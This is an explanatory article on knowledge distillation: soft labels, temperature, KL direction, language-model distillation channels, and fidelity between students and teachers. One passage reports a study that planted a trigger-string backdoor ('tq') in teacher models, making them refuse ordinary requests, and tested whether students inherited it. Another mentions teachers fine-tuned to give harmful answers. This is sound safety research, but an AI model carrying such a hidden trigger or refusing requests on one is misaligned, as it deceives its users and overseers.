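# What Soft Labels and Teacher Logits Pass On in Distillation Beyond the Intended Task

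## How a student model learns from a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A large model, or a group of models whose predictions are averaged, can be too slow or expensive to serve to many users. Developers usually distil to replace it with a smaller student that gives nearly the same answers, but they also do so to merge several specialised models into one. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed a group of models into a single small one before *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and standard form. In that paper's speech-recognition test, one network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and ten such networks averaged together reached 61.1%. A single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

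A teacher's outputs reflect more than its skill at the task. Along with the teacher's accuracy, the student may pick up its misplaced confidence, its biases, text it memorised, or a behavioural tendency that nobody meant to teach. How much of this transfers depends partly on what the student receives from the teacher during training, which differs considerably between forms of distillation.

### Logits, temperature and labels

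A classifier's last step is to compute one raw score for every possible answer. These scores are the logits. In an image classifier the possible answers are classes such as "cat" or "truck". In a language model they are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary, and the model computes a fresh set of logits for each position in the text. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

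$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose a model gives "cat", "dog" and "truck" the logits 5, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At temperature 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The order stays the same, but the less likely answers have enough probability to affect training.

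A hard label is a single answer used as a training target, such as "cat". It may come from a human annotator or from the teacher, as either its top choice or a sampled answer. A soft label is the teacher's whole probability distribution over the possible answers. The probabilities below the top answer hold what Hinton called dark knowledge. The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student trains to match the teacher. It can be the teacher's own training data or entirely unlabelled data, since the teacher supplies the targets.

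### Cross-entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

Training needs a number for how far the student's distribution $q$ is from the target $p$. The standard one is cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

With a hard label $y$, all the target probability sits on one answer and the sum shrinks to $-\log q_y$, so only the probability that the student gives to that answer counts directly. With a soft label every answer contributes. Even a perfect student does not bring this number to zero, because cross-entropy splits into two parts:

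$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, measures the spread of the teacher's distribution, and the student cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the student's and teacher's distributions are identical. Minimising cross-entropy with a soft label is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence.

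KL divergence is not symmetric. With the teacher first, as above, it is the forward KL. The reverse KL puts the student first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher gives two answers 49.5% each and a third answer 1%. One imperfect student spreads its probability evenly over all three, and another puts 98% on the first answer and 1% on each of the others. Using natural logarithms, forward KL is lower for the even student (0.36 versus 1.59), while reverse KL is lower for the one-sided student (0.63 versus 0.91). Forward KL penalizes a student for missing answers the teacher gives, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving answers the teacher rarely gives. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates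 the same effect with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL stretches the student across both peaks, and reverse KL settles it on one. In theory, forward KL should therefore pass on more of a teacher's rare behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is wanted.

### Hinton's combined loss

When correct answers are available for the transfer set, Hinton and his co-authors found it best to train on both kinds of label at once. Their loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies. Writing $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ for the correct hard label, it is

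$$L = \alpha\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big) + \beta\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big)$$

The soft term uses the same raised temperature for both models. The hard term uses temperature 1, as does the finished student. The best results generally came with a considerably lower weight $\alpha$ on the hard labels. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Wang and Yoon, 2020) gives the same sum without the $T^2$, so changing the temperature shifts the balance between the two terms.

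The reason lies in the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust each of the student's logits $z_i$. For the soft term, with teacher logits $v_i$, it is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\big(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\big) \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. The approximation holds when the temperature is high compared with the logits and each model's logits average to zero. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$. The other appears because flattening both distributions also shrinks the gap between them. Doubling an already high temperature thus cuts the gradient to about a quarter, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores it.

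At high temperatures the student in effect copies the teacher's logits, including the very negative ones, as in Caruana's earlier method. At lower temperatures it mostly ignores the very negative ones. Hinton and his co-authors noted that the teacher's training poorly constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also hold something the teacher learned. In their handwritten-digit experiments, a student with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while one with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a small student learns better when it ignores some of the very negative logits.

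### Three channels for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each prediction depends on the text so far. Distilling one therefore requires choosing whose text the teacher and student will predict, a choice that doesn't arise with an image classifier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three channels that differ in this choice. In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a response, and $c_t$ is the prompt together with the response up to that point.

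The simplest channel is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's rollouts, a rollout being a complete response to a prompt. The teacher writes the text, and the student trains to predict it token by token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

The student sees only which token the teacher picked. This is hard-label distillation, but it is close to soft-label distillation because the labels are sampled from the teacher's distribution. Averaged over many samples at temperature 1, the student's loss $-\log q(y_t \mid c_t)$ equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution. A single sample gives a much noisier estimate of the same quantity. The equality fails if the developer discards some responses or samples at another temperature.

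SFT needs only text from the teacher, so the teacher can be another company's model. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers without access to their weights, logits or hidden reasoning. *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) describes students fine-tuned on records of web searches by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. One student reached 66.4% on a selection of hard search questions after training on 7,611 of these records. According to NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Kimi K3 also generated the data used to fine-tune Nemotron 3.5 Super, a large released model, for a reasoning mode that uses fewer tokens.

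Off-policy distillation gives the student the teacher's full next-token distribution, on text that the student did not write. In the version that Askin and colleagues study, the teacher writes the text and the loss is the forward KL at each position:

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

The text can also come from elsewhere, such as pretraining data. NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, from the larger Nemotron 3 Super on a trillion tokens of such data. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take enormous space, so the recipe keeps the teacher's 128 highest logits and one slot for all the remaining probability. Lightning could therefore learn the total probability its teacher gave to the other tokens, but not how that probability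 was divided among them. The loss gives a weight of 0.9 to the KL term and 0.1 to ordinary cross-entropy with the actual next token, which is Hinton's combination at a very different scale. NVIDIA distilled Nemotron 3.5 Super from the still larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, using a modified reverse KL instead. The direction of the divergence is thus a separate choice from the source of the text.

In on-policy distillation the student writes. The teacher reads each of the student's responses and supplies probabilities along it:

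$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log q(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p(y_t \mid c_t)\big)\Big]$$

This expectation is the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole responses. It is appealing because a deployed student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and a teacher's answer doesn't show how to continue after an error the teacher would never make. Song and Zheng cite an older result from imitation learning that a small error rate on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, produce a total loss that grows with the square of the sequence length.

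In its simplest form, shown in the formula, the student receives only one number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student has just written. If that number is low, the update makes the token less likely but does not indicate a better one. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this shortcut as noisy and often unstable, so DeepSeek computes the reverse KL over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. It trains one student this way from more than ten specialist teachers, in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own weight in the loss. The system stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the logits from it when training needs them.

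Merging specialist models is now the most common reported use of on-policy distillation among large developers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of it at NVIDIA, with some second-round teachers starting from the student produced by the first. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Kuaishou merged five experts into one coding model. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash. In their tests on a Qwen3 model, it beat off-policy fine-tuning, and the student retained nearly all of each teacher's capability. Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds two cases with other aims. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models learned from larger ones, both off-policy and on-policy. GLM-5 learned from its own earlier checkpoints, which Zhang interprets as a guard against losing skills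 during later training.

A teacher and student share an initialisation when the teacher is an earlier version of the student or when both were trained from the same base model. Shared initialisation matters for subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait.

A single model can learn through all three channels. Nemotron 3.5 Super's training included off-policy distillation from Nemotron 3 Ultra, SFT on text from Kimi K3, and on-policy distillation from several specialist models. An odd behavior in that model could therefore come from any of these teachers or from the ordinary training data.

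### When a property counts as inherited

Developers use distillation to teach a student model a task, such as recognising speech or writing code. Anything else the student learns from the teacher is beyond the intended task. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes even without distillation, so a shared property alone does not show that the student got it from the teacher. A property counts as inherited if the distilled student has more of it than both an independent student (a model of the same size trained without the teacher) and a student distilled in the same way from a teacher that lacks the property.

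*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that without an independent student, researchers can mistake a behavior learned from the data for one inherited from the teacher. The team planted a backdoor in teachers from three model families, making them refuse an ordinary request whenever the rare string "tq" followed it. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings. The distilled students scored 0.91 in the Llama family, 0.81 in Gemma and 0.51 in Qwen. Independent students, trained on the same 150 poisoned examples without a teacher, scored 0.89 in Llama and 0.77 in Gemma, so they had learned the backdoor from the data. The teacher made a large difference only in Qwen, where the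 independent students scored 0.01.

Even the Qwen result leaves some doubt about what the teacher contributed. The independent students trained on human-written answers to the clean prompts, while the distilled students trained on the teacher's answers, which are easier for a small model of the same family to fit. Sumit and colleagues suggest that this may leave the distilled students more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. Training a student of a clean teacher with the same 150 poisoned examples would help separate this effect from any effect of the teacher's backdoor, since the clean teacher's answers would be about as easy to fit.

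The second comparison is meant to detect effects of distillation itself. For instance, soft labels are flatter than hard ones, so a student might become less confident whichever teacher it had. Askin and colleagues provide something close to this control in their work on misaligned teachers, models fine-tuned to give harmful answers. One of their starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before any distillation, so only a rise above that level needs explaining. When they used the same three channels to train misaligned students from an aligned teacher, misalignment fell to near the starting models' level. This is not an exact control, since the other students began aligned, but it is evidence against the idea that the training procedure produces misalignment whatever the teacher.

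Some properties occur in every teacher. All language models, for example, are overconfident on some questions and have memorised some text. For these properties, the second comparison has to be between teachers that have more of the property and teachers that have less. If students inherit the property, students of the teachers with more of it should also have more.

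## What information a soft label carries

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photo the logits 5 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "truck". At temperature 1 the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01, and at temperature 4 into 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. The hard label is "cat" in both cases. The soft label also contains the teacher's confidence in "cat" and the way it divides the remaining probability between the wrong answers. A photo of a cat asleep on a truck might get the logits 5, 0 and 3. The hard label and the teacher's confidence in "cat" would be the same, but the probabilities of "fox" and "truck" would be swapped.

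The ratio between two of the probabilities depends only on the temperature and the gap between their logits $v_i$ and $v_j$:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\Big(\frac{v_i - v_j}{T}\Big)$$

A precisely recorded soft label contains every difference between the teacher's logits, whatever the temperature. If the logits for "cat" and "fox" are 5 and 3, then at temperature 1 "cat" is about 7.4 times as likely as "fox", and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, the difference between the logits. At temperature 4 the ratio is about 1.65 and its logarithm is about 0.5, which multiplied by the temperature gives 2 again. The soft label doesn't preserve the logits' absolute values, because adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $N$ classes, a soft label therefore amounts to $N-1$ real numbers, whereas a hard label only identifies one class.

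Temperature changes how much each probability in a soft label matters in training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the reverse is true. These small probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at temperature 1 they have almost no effect on the loss. At temperature 20, the 3 in the first example would get half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about 35% as much.

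The effect on training is easiest to see in an untrained student that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third. At temperature 1, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the target. With the hard label "cat", the gradients are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, so training raises "cat" and lowers "fox" and "truck" equally. With the soft label, they are −0.54, 0.21 and 0.33, so training lowers "fox" more slowly than "truck". The gradient for "fox" reaches zero once the student gives it a probability of 12%, whereas with the hard label it stays positive however small that probability gets.

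### From soft labels to logits

The approximate gradient given earlier, under which a student at high temperature copies its teacher's logits, follows from the softmax in two steps. First, shift each model's logits so that they average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Second, if $T$ is large compared with the logits, replace $e^{x/T}$ with the nearly equal $1 + x/T$. The sum in the softmax's denominator then comes to $N$. With $z_i$ for the student's logits and $v_i$ for the teacher's, the two models' probabilities become

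$$q_i^{(T)} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{z_i}{NT}, \qquad p_i^{(T)} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{v_i}{NT}$$

The gradient is the gap between them divided by $T$, and the two terms $1/N$ cancel:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2} = \frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\left[\frac{1}{2NT^2}\sum_j (z_j - v_j)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the squared distance between the two sets of logits, up to a constant. The student is in effect running a regression on the teacher's logits, and an error of one unit on "truck" increases the loss as much as an error of one unit on "cat".

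The temperature needed for the approximation to be accurate depends on the logits. In the cat example, the logits are 2.33, 0.33 and −2.67 after being shifted to average zero. At temperature 4, the approximation gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, while the true values are 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15. At temperature 20, it is within 0.002 of the true values.

### A digit missing from the transfer set

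Hinton and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, to test how much soft labels pass on. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels without dropout or shifted images, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at temperature 20. The smaller network never saw a shifted image, so some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images seems to have reached the smaller network through the soft labels on unshifted ones.

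They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. With hard labels, a student trained on this set could not learn to answer "3", because every example would push that logit down. The distilled student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it recognised 87% of the threes without having seen one in training. Most of the errors occurred because training without threes left the bias for "3", a constant added to that logit for every image, too low. When the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on threes.

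In a more drastic run, the researchers trained the student only on 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after they lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. Even if all the remaining errors were on the eight digits it had never seen, it recognised more than four fifths of the images of those digits. The researchers chose both corrections to give the best result on the test set, so 109 errors and 13.2% are best cases, while the 206 errors were measured without a correction.

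The student must have learned about 3s from the labels on other digits. The probability of "3" in the label for a 5 or an 8 depends on how much the image's strokes resemble a 3, and from thousands of these probabilities the student can learn roughly what a 3 looks like. Leaving 3s out of the transfer set therefore did not prevent the student from learning about them from the teacher.

### When soft labels determine the whole teacher

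A student that reproduces its teacher's outputs on some inputs may have little freedom left on the others. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, explain why with a linear classifier. It multiplies $m$ input features by weights, adds a bias, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result, $w^\top x + b$. A student learning from hard labels $y_i$, each either 1 or −1, has to satisfy one inequality per example:

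$$y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) > 0$$

If any boundary separates the classes, many do, and the labels don't favour one over another. A soft label reveals the teacher's logit $z_i$, which turns each inequality into an equation:

$$w^\top x_i + b = z_i$$

The $m$ weights and the bias make $m+1$ unknowns, so $m+1$ linearly independent equations have exactly one solution. The teacher's weights and bias satisfy all the equations, so they are that solution.

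Suppose a linear teacher with a single input feature gives logits of −2 and 2 to two examples, at 1 and 3. A linear student trained on hard labels can put its boundary anywhere between 1 and 3. A student that matches the soft labels (probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88) must fit the line through both logits, which has slope 2 and crosses zero at 2. It therefore agrees with the teacher on every input, even at 50 or −700.

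Phuong and Lampert (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* that when soft labels determine the teacher's weights uniquely, training finds those weights for a linear student that starts from zero weights and follows gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Their classifier has no bias, so $d$ examples are enough for $d$ features. With fewer, the student learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space that the examples span, which means it copies the teacher exactly in the directions the data covers and learns nothing in the rest. They obtained nearly the same result for deep linear networks, which stack several layers without any nonlinear step between them.

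The student recovers a linear teacher's weights whether or not they are useful. This includes any weight the teacher gives to features unrelated to the task, along with anything the teacher memorised.

The proof doesn't apply exactly to ordinary deep networks. Their logits are not linear in their weights, so a handful of examples doesn't give a system of linear equations with one solution. Different weights can compute the same function (swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the output), and two functions can agree on the whole transfer set but disagree elsewhere. A small student may also be unable to match its teacher even on the transfer set.

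Soft labels tend to bring a student's predictions closer to its teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the chance of student and teacher disagreeing falls as a power of the number of examples, and falls faster when the student learns from soft labels alone. Ojha and colleagues compared decision boundaries. They trained a teacher on ordinary grey MNIST digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted over patches of photographs, but trained the students only on the grey ones. They then compared the students' predictions with the teacher's across planes drawn through triplets of images, with a score of 1 for identical predictions. An independent student scored 0.42 on coloured digits and 0.47 on photographic backgrounds, while a distilled student scored 0.67 and 0.59. The distilled student had moved towards the teacher on images unlike any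 it had trained on, but it was still far from a copy.

### Similar classes or weighted examples

Researchers have given at least four explanations for why soft labels make students more accurate. These explanations differ in how much the benefit depends on the particular teacher. If soft labels help merely because they are soft, almost any teacher would do, and a student could benefit without picking up anything peculiar to its own teacher.

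Hinton and colleagues attributed the benefit of soft labels to the information they carry about similarities between classes. Given a photo of a BMW, a network assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability but "carrot" a far smaller one, and a student can learn from the difference. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) considered another possibility, that soft labels work by making clear examples count for more and doubtful ones for less. The part of the gradient that concerns the correct class looks like ordinary training with each example weighted by the teacher's confidence.

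To find out, they distilled four image classifiers into students of the same size and design, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The teachers' error rates ranged from 16.9% to 18.3%, and ordinary distillation lowered them by 0.99 percentage points on average. One variant used hard labels and took only each example's weight from the teacher. The average gain fell to 0.11 points, and the largest student did worse than its teacher. Another variant kept the teacher's probability for its top answer and shuffled the rest among the other classes, so that "garbage truck" might get the value meant for "carrot". All four networks still improved, by 0.38 points on average. More than half of the gain from ordinary distillation thus depended on which wrong answer got which probability, but over a third remained without that information.

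Furlanello's weights came from the teacher's highest probability even when its top answer was wrong. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, argue that the relevant number is its confidence in the correct class. At temperature 1 and without hard labels, distillation multiplies the gradient on the correct logit by

$$\frac{p_t - q_t}{1 - q_t}$$

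where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the correct class. If the student is at 0.5, an example on which the teacher gives 0.95 has a factor of 0.9, and one on which it gives 0.6 has a factor of 0.2. With a confident but wrong teacher, weighting by the highest probability would do the opposite of what distillation does.

Tang and colleagues also built artificial soft labels that each keep part of a real one. "Confidence only" keeps the teacher's probability for the correct class and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. "Similarity only" uses the resemblance between classes in the teacher's last layer, so all images of a class get the same label. Label smoothing, which uses no teacher, takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs,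 on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Training target | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Similarity only | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Confidence only | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Confidence and similarity | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full soft labels | 75.94 | 77.49 |
| Soft labels with the small probabilities evened out | 76.17 | 77.85 |

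On CIFAR-100, full soft labels added 3.43 points: 1.36 from smoothing alone, 1.21 from the teacher's confidence on each image, and 0.86 from the relative probabilities the teacher gave the wrong classes. On ImageNet, the total gain was 1.15 points, and the teacher's confidence added only 0.17 to the gain from smoothing, about the same as the variation between runs. The split depends on the dataset, and adding the components in a different order would also change it.

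In experiments on synthetic data with controlled class similarity, labels that carried only the teacher's confidence gave 57.05% accuracy when the classes had nothing in common, compared with 55.97% for full soft labels. When classes within a group were fairly similar, labels that carried only similarity information came within half a point of full soft labels. These similarity-only labels also raised accuracy from 38.45% to 51.90% even when there was no similarity to convey, so some of their benefit probably comes from their softness.

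The labels in the last row of the table keep the 25 highest of 100 probabilities on CIFAR-100, or the 500 highest of 1,000 on ImageNet, and make the rest equal. Students trained on them did no worse than students trained on full labels, and did somewhat better on ImageNet. At a raised temperature, much of the detail in the very small probabilities therefore appears to be noise, at least for accuracy, though it might still identify the teacher. NVIDIA's practice of storing only the 128 highest logits would remove that detail.

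Class similarities are not very specific to a teacher. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compared a smaller and a larger network trained on photos of bird species. For 78% of the training images, the two networks shared at least two of their top three answers. If two teachers largely agree on which birds look alike, a student that learns this from one of them has learned mostly about birds rather than about that teacher. Larger teachers did spread probability more evenly over the wrong answers, which Li and colleagues think is why a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student.

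### Softness as regularisation

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, put more weight on softness itself. Regularisation is any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, and label smoothing is one such measure. With a hard label $y$ (written as a vector with a single 1), a mixing weight $\alpha$ and temperature 1, the two training targets are

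$$\text{smoothing: } (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}, \qquad \text{distillation: } (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p$$

Label smoothing and distillation both train a model on a mix of the hard label and a second distribution. They differ only in that second distribution, which is uniform in label smoothing and comes from a teacher in distillation. Label smoothing is therefore distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability.

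This suggests that bad teachers should also help, and they did. Yuan and colleagues trained ResNet18 for a single pass through CIFAR-100, reaching 15.48% accuracy. With this teacher, a small student that reached 68.38% by itself got to 70.65%, and with a fully trained ResNet18 it reached only slightly more, 71.05%. Using the small student as the teacher raised ResNet18 from 75.87% to 77.28%. A hand-made "virtual teacher", which always gives the correct class the highest probability and all the others equal probability, improved a large ImageNet model by 0.48 points.

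The virtual teacher is better evidence that class similarities are unnecessary than the network with 15% accuracy. On 100 classes, that network is fifteen times more accurate than chance and may well have already learned that a maple resembles an oak, so its success as a teacher doesn't prove that such similarities are unnecessary.

Evidence also suggests that softness alone is not enough to help a student. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, 2019) found that training a teacher with label smoothing can make it more accurate but its students less accurate. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had 0.59%, but its student had 0.91%. Because dropout and smoothing changed together, this comparison can't isolate the effect of smoothing. A test on the ten-class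 CIFAR-10 dataset is more convincing because it compared targets of equal softness. Students of teachers trained on hard labels beat students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of smoothed teachers did no better than the directly smoothed students, and sometimes did worse.

Müller and colleagues argue that smoothing pushes all images of a class into one tight cluster, equally far from every other class. A 2 that looks like a 3 then gets nearly the same logits as one that looks like a 7. They estimated how much information the gap between two logits carries about which training image produced it. For smoothed teachers, the estimate fell during training to slightly above the natural logarithm of 2, the amount the gap would carry if it identified only which of two classes the image belonged to.

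Others have disputed the practical conclusion. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that students of smoothed teachers did about as well on new images, or better, and that the teacher's accuracy mattered more than smoothing. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) traces the conflict partly to temperature, because raising the temperature makes distillation from a smoothed teacher ineffective. That fits the MNIST result, where the students matched logits, which is equivalent to a high temperature, but not the CIFAR-10 result, where Müller and colleagues distilled the smoothed teachers at temperature 1. Tang and colleagues also saw the harm on CIFAR-100 at a raised temperature, where smoothing improved the teacher by 1.3 points but made the student 1.0 points worse.

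Regularisation probably explains a large part of the gain in accuracy, about two fifths of it in the table above. It can't explain how the student in the missing-digit experiment learned to recognise threes, because that required wrong-answer probabilities that vary from image to image. Uniform smoothing gives "3" the same small probability on every image of another digit, so the student could not have learned about threes from it, or from labels that keep only the teacher's confidence.

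### Less noise than a single label

The remaining account starts from the fact that a hard label is often partly a matter of luck. If 70% of people would call a blurry photo a wolf and 30% a husky, the dataset contains one of those answers. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical perspective on distillation*, consider an ideal "Bayes teacher" that supplies the true probabilities, here 0.7 and 0.3. The student's expected loss is the same as with hard labels, but its variance is lower. Writing $\ell$ for the loss on an input $x$ with a randomly drawn label,

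$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x)\big]$$

and the Bayes teacher removes the second term, the part due to the draw of the label.

Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error by the average squared gap between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. This helps explain why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one, because a classifier can always choose the right answer and still give it a probability of 0.99 where 0.7 would be correct. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) found that teachers closer to the true probabilities led to steadier training and more accurate students.

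*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that Menon's analysis doesn't establish that a less noisy training signal makes the student more accurate. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, offer an answer for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression. Their student receives only some of the teacher's input features. They prove that it ends up with the same weights whether it learns from labels or from the teacher, but that it gets there faster with the teacher, and that this speedup grows with the randomness of the labels. They also trained small GPT-2 language models on web text sorted by how unpredictable it was. Distilled students needed fewer steps on every portion, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

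This account fits language well but handwritten digits badly. Many different words can follow most sentences, and the training text contains only one of them, whereas hardly anyone would label a clear 2 as a 7. Phuong and Lampert had already objected to a related theory on the grounds that distillation also helps when the original labels contain no noise. A digit classifier gives tiny probabilities to wrong answers, which a temperature of 20 makes larger. These probabilities reflect how that network represents the image, not how often people would choose those answers.

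The proof by Xie and colleagues also assumes that the teacher has fitted the data as well as its kind of model can. Suppose a teacher gives "wolf" 0.9 for every snowy photo, though the true probability is 0.7. Hard labels would be noisy, but over many snowy photos they would average out to 0.7, and a student trained on them would learn the correct figure. The teacher's soft labels are 0.9 every time. Because they are less noisy than hard labels, a student needs fewer examples to learn the mistake.

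## How closely students copy their teachers

A student can inherit a teacher's mistakes only as far as it copies the teacher. A linear student can copy a linear teacher exactly, but deep networks usually match their teachers much less closely. The closeness of the match is called fidelity, and there are two common ways to measure it on a set of $n$ test inputs. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer, and average KL divergence compares their whole distributions:

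$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big\{\arg\max_j p_j(x_i) = \arg\max_j q_j(x_i)\big\}, \qquad \text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,q(x_i)\big)$$

Top-answer agreement and KL divergence can conflict as measures of how closely a student matches its teacher. If a teacher gives two answers 51% and 49% and the student gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ, but the divergence is just 0.0008. If the teacher gives 90% and 10% and the student 60% and 40%, their top answers match, but the divergence is 0.23.

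Fidelity also differs from accuracy. A student that corrects some of its teacher's mistakes becomes more accurate but less faithful. Two accurate models often agree without any copying, because both are usually right. A model with 95% accuracy must agree with any model with 75% accuracy on at least 70% of inputs, but can agree with one with 55% accuracy on at most 60%. So Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, also measured how well each teacher agreed with students distilled from a different, separately trained teacher. Only agreement above that level is evidence that a student copied its own teacher.

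### Agreement between identical networks

Many of the experiments used self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same size and design. Such a student could match its teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights. In one easy case, the teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images, with a test accuracy of about 85%. Given enough unlabelled handwriting, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

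With a larger network, ResNet-56, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added synthetic images to the transfer set. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so it lost accuracy as the extra images brought it closer to the teacher. Agreement was 85.5% on ImageNet and 86.5% for a classifier of film reviews. It was higher when the student copied the average of five teachers, at 88.4% and 90.8% respectively.

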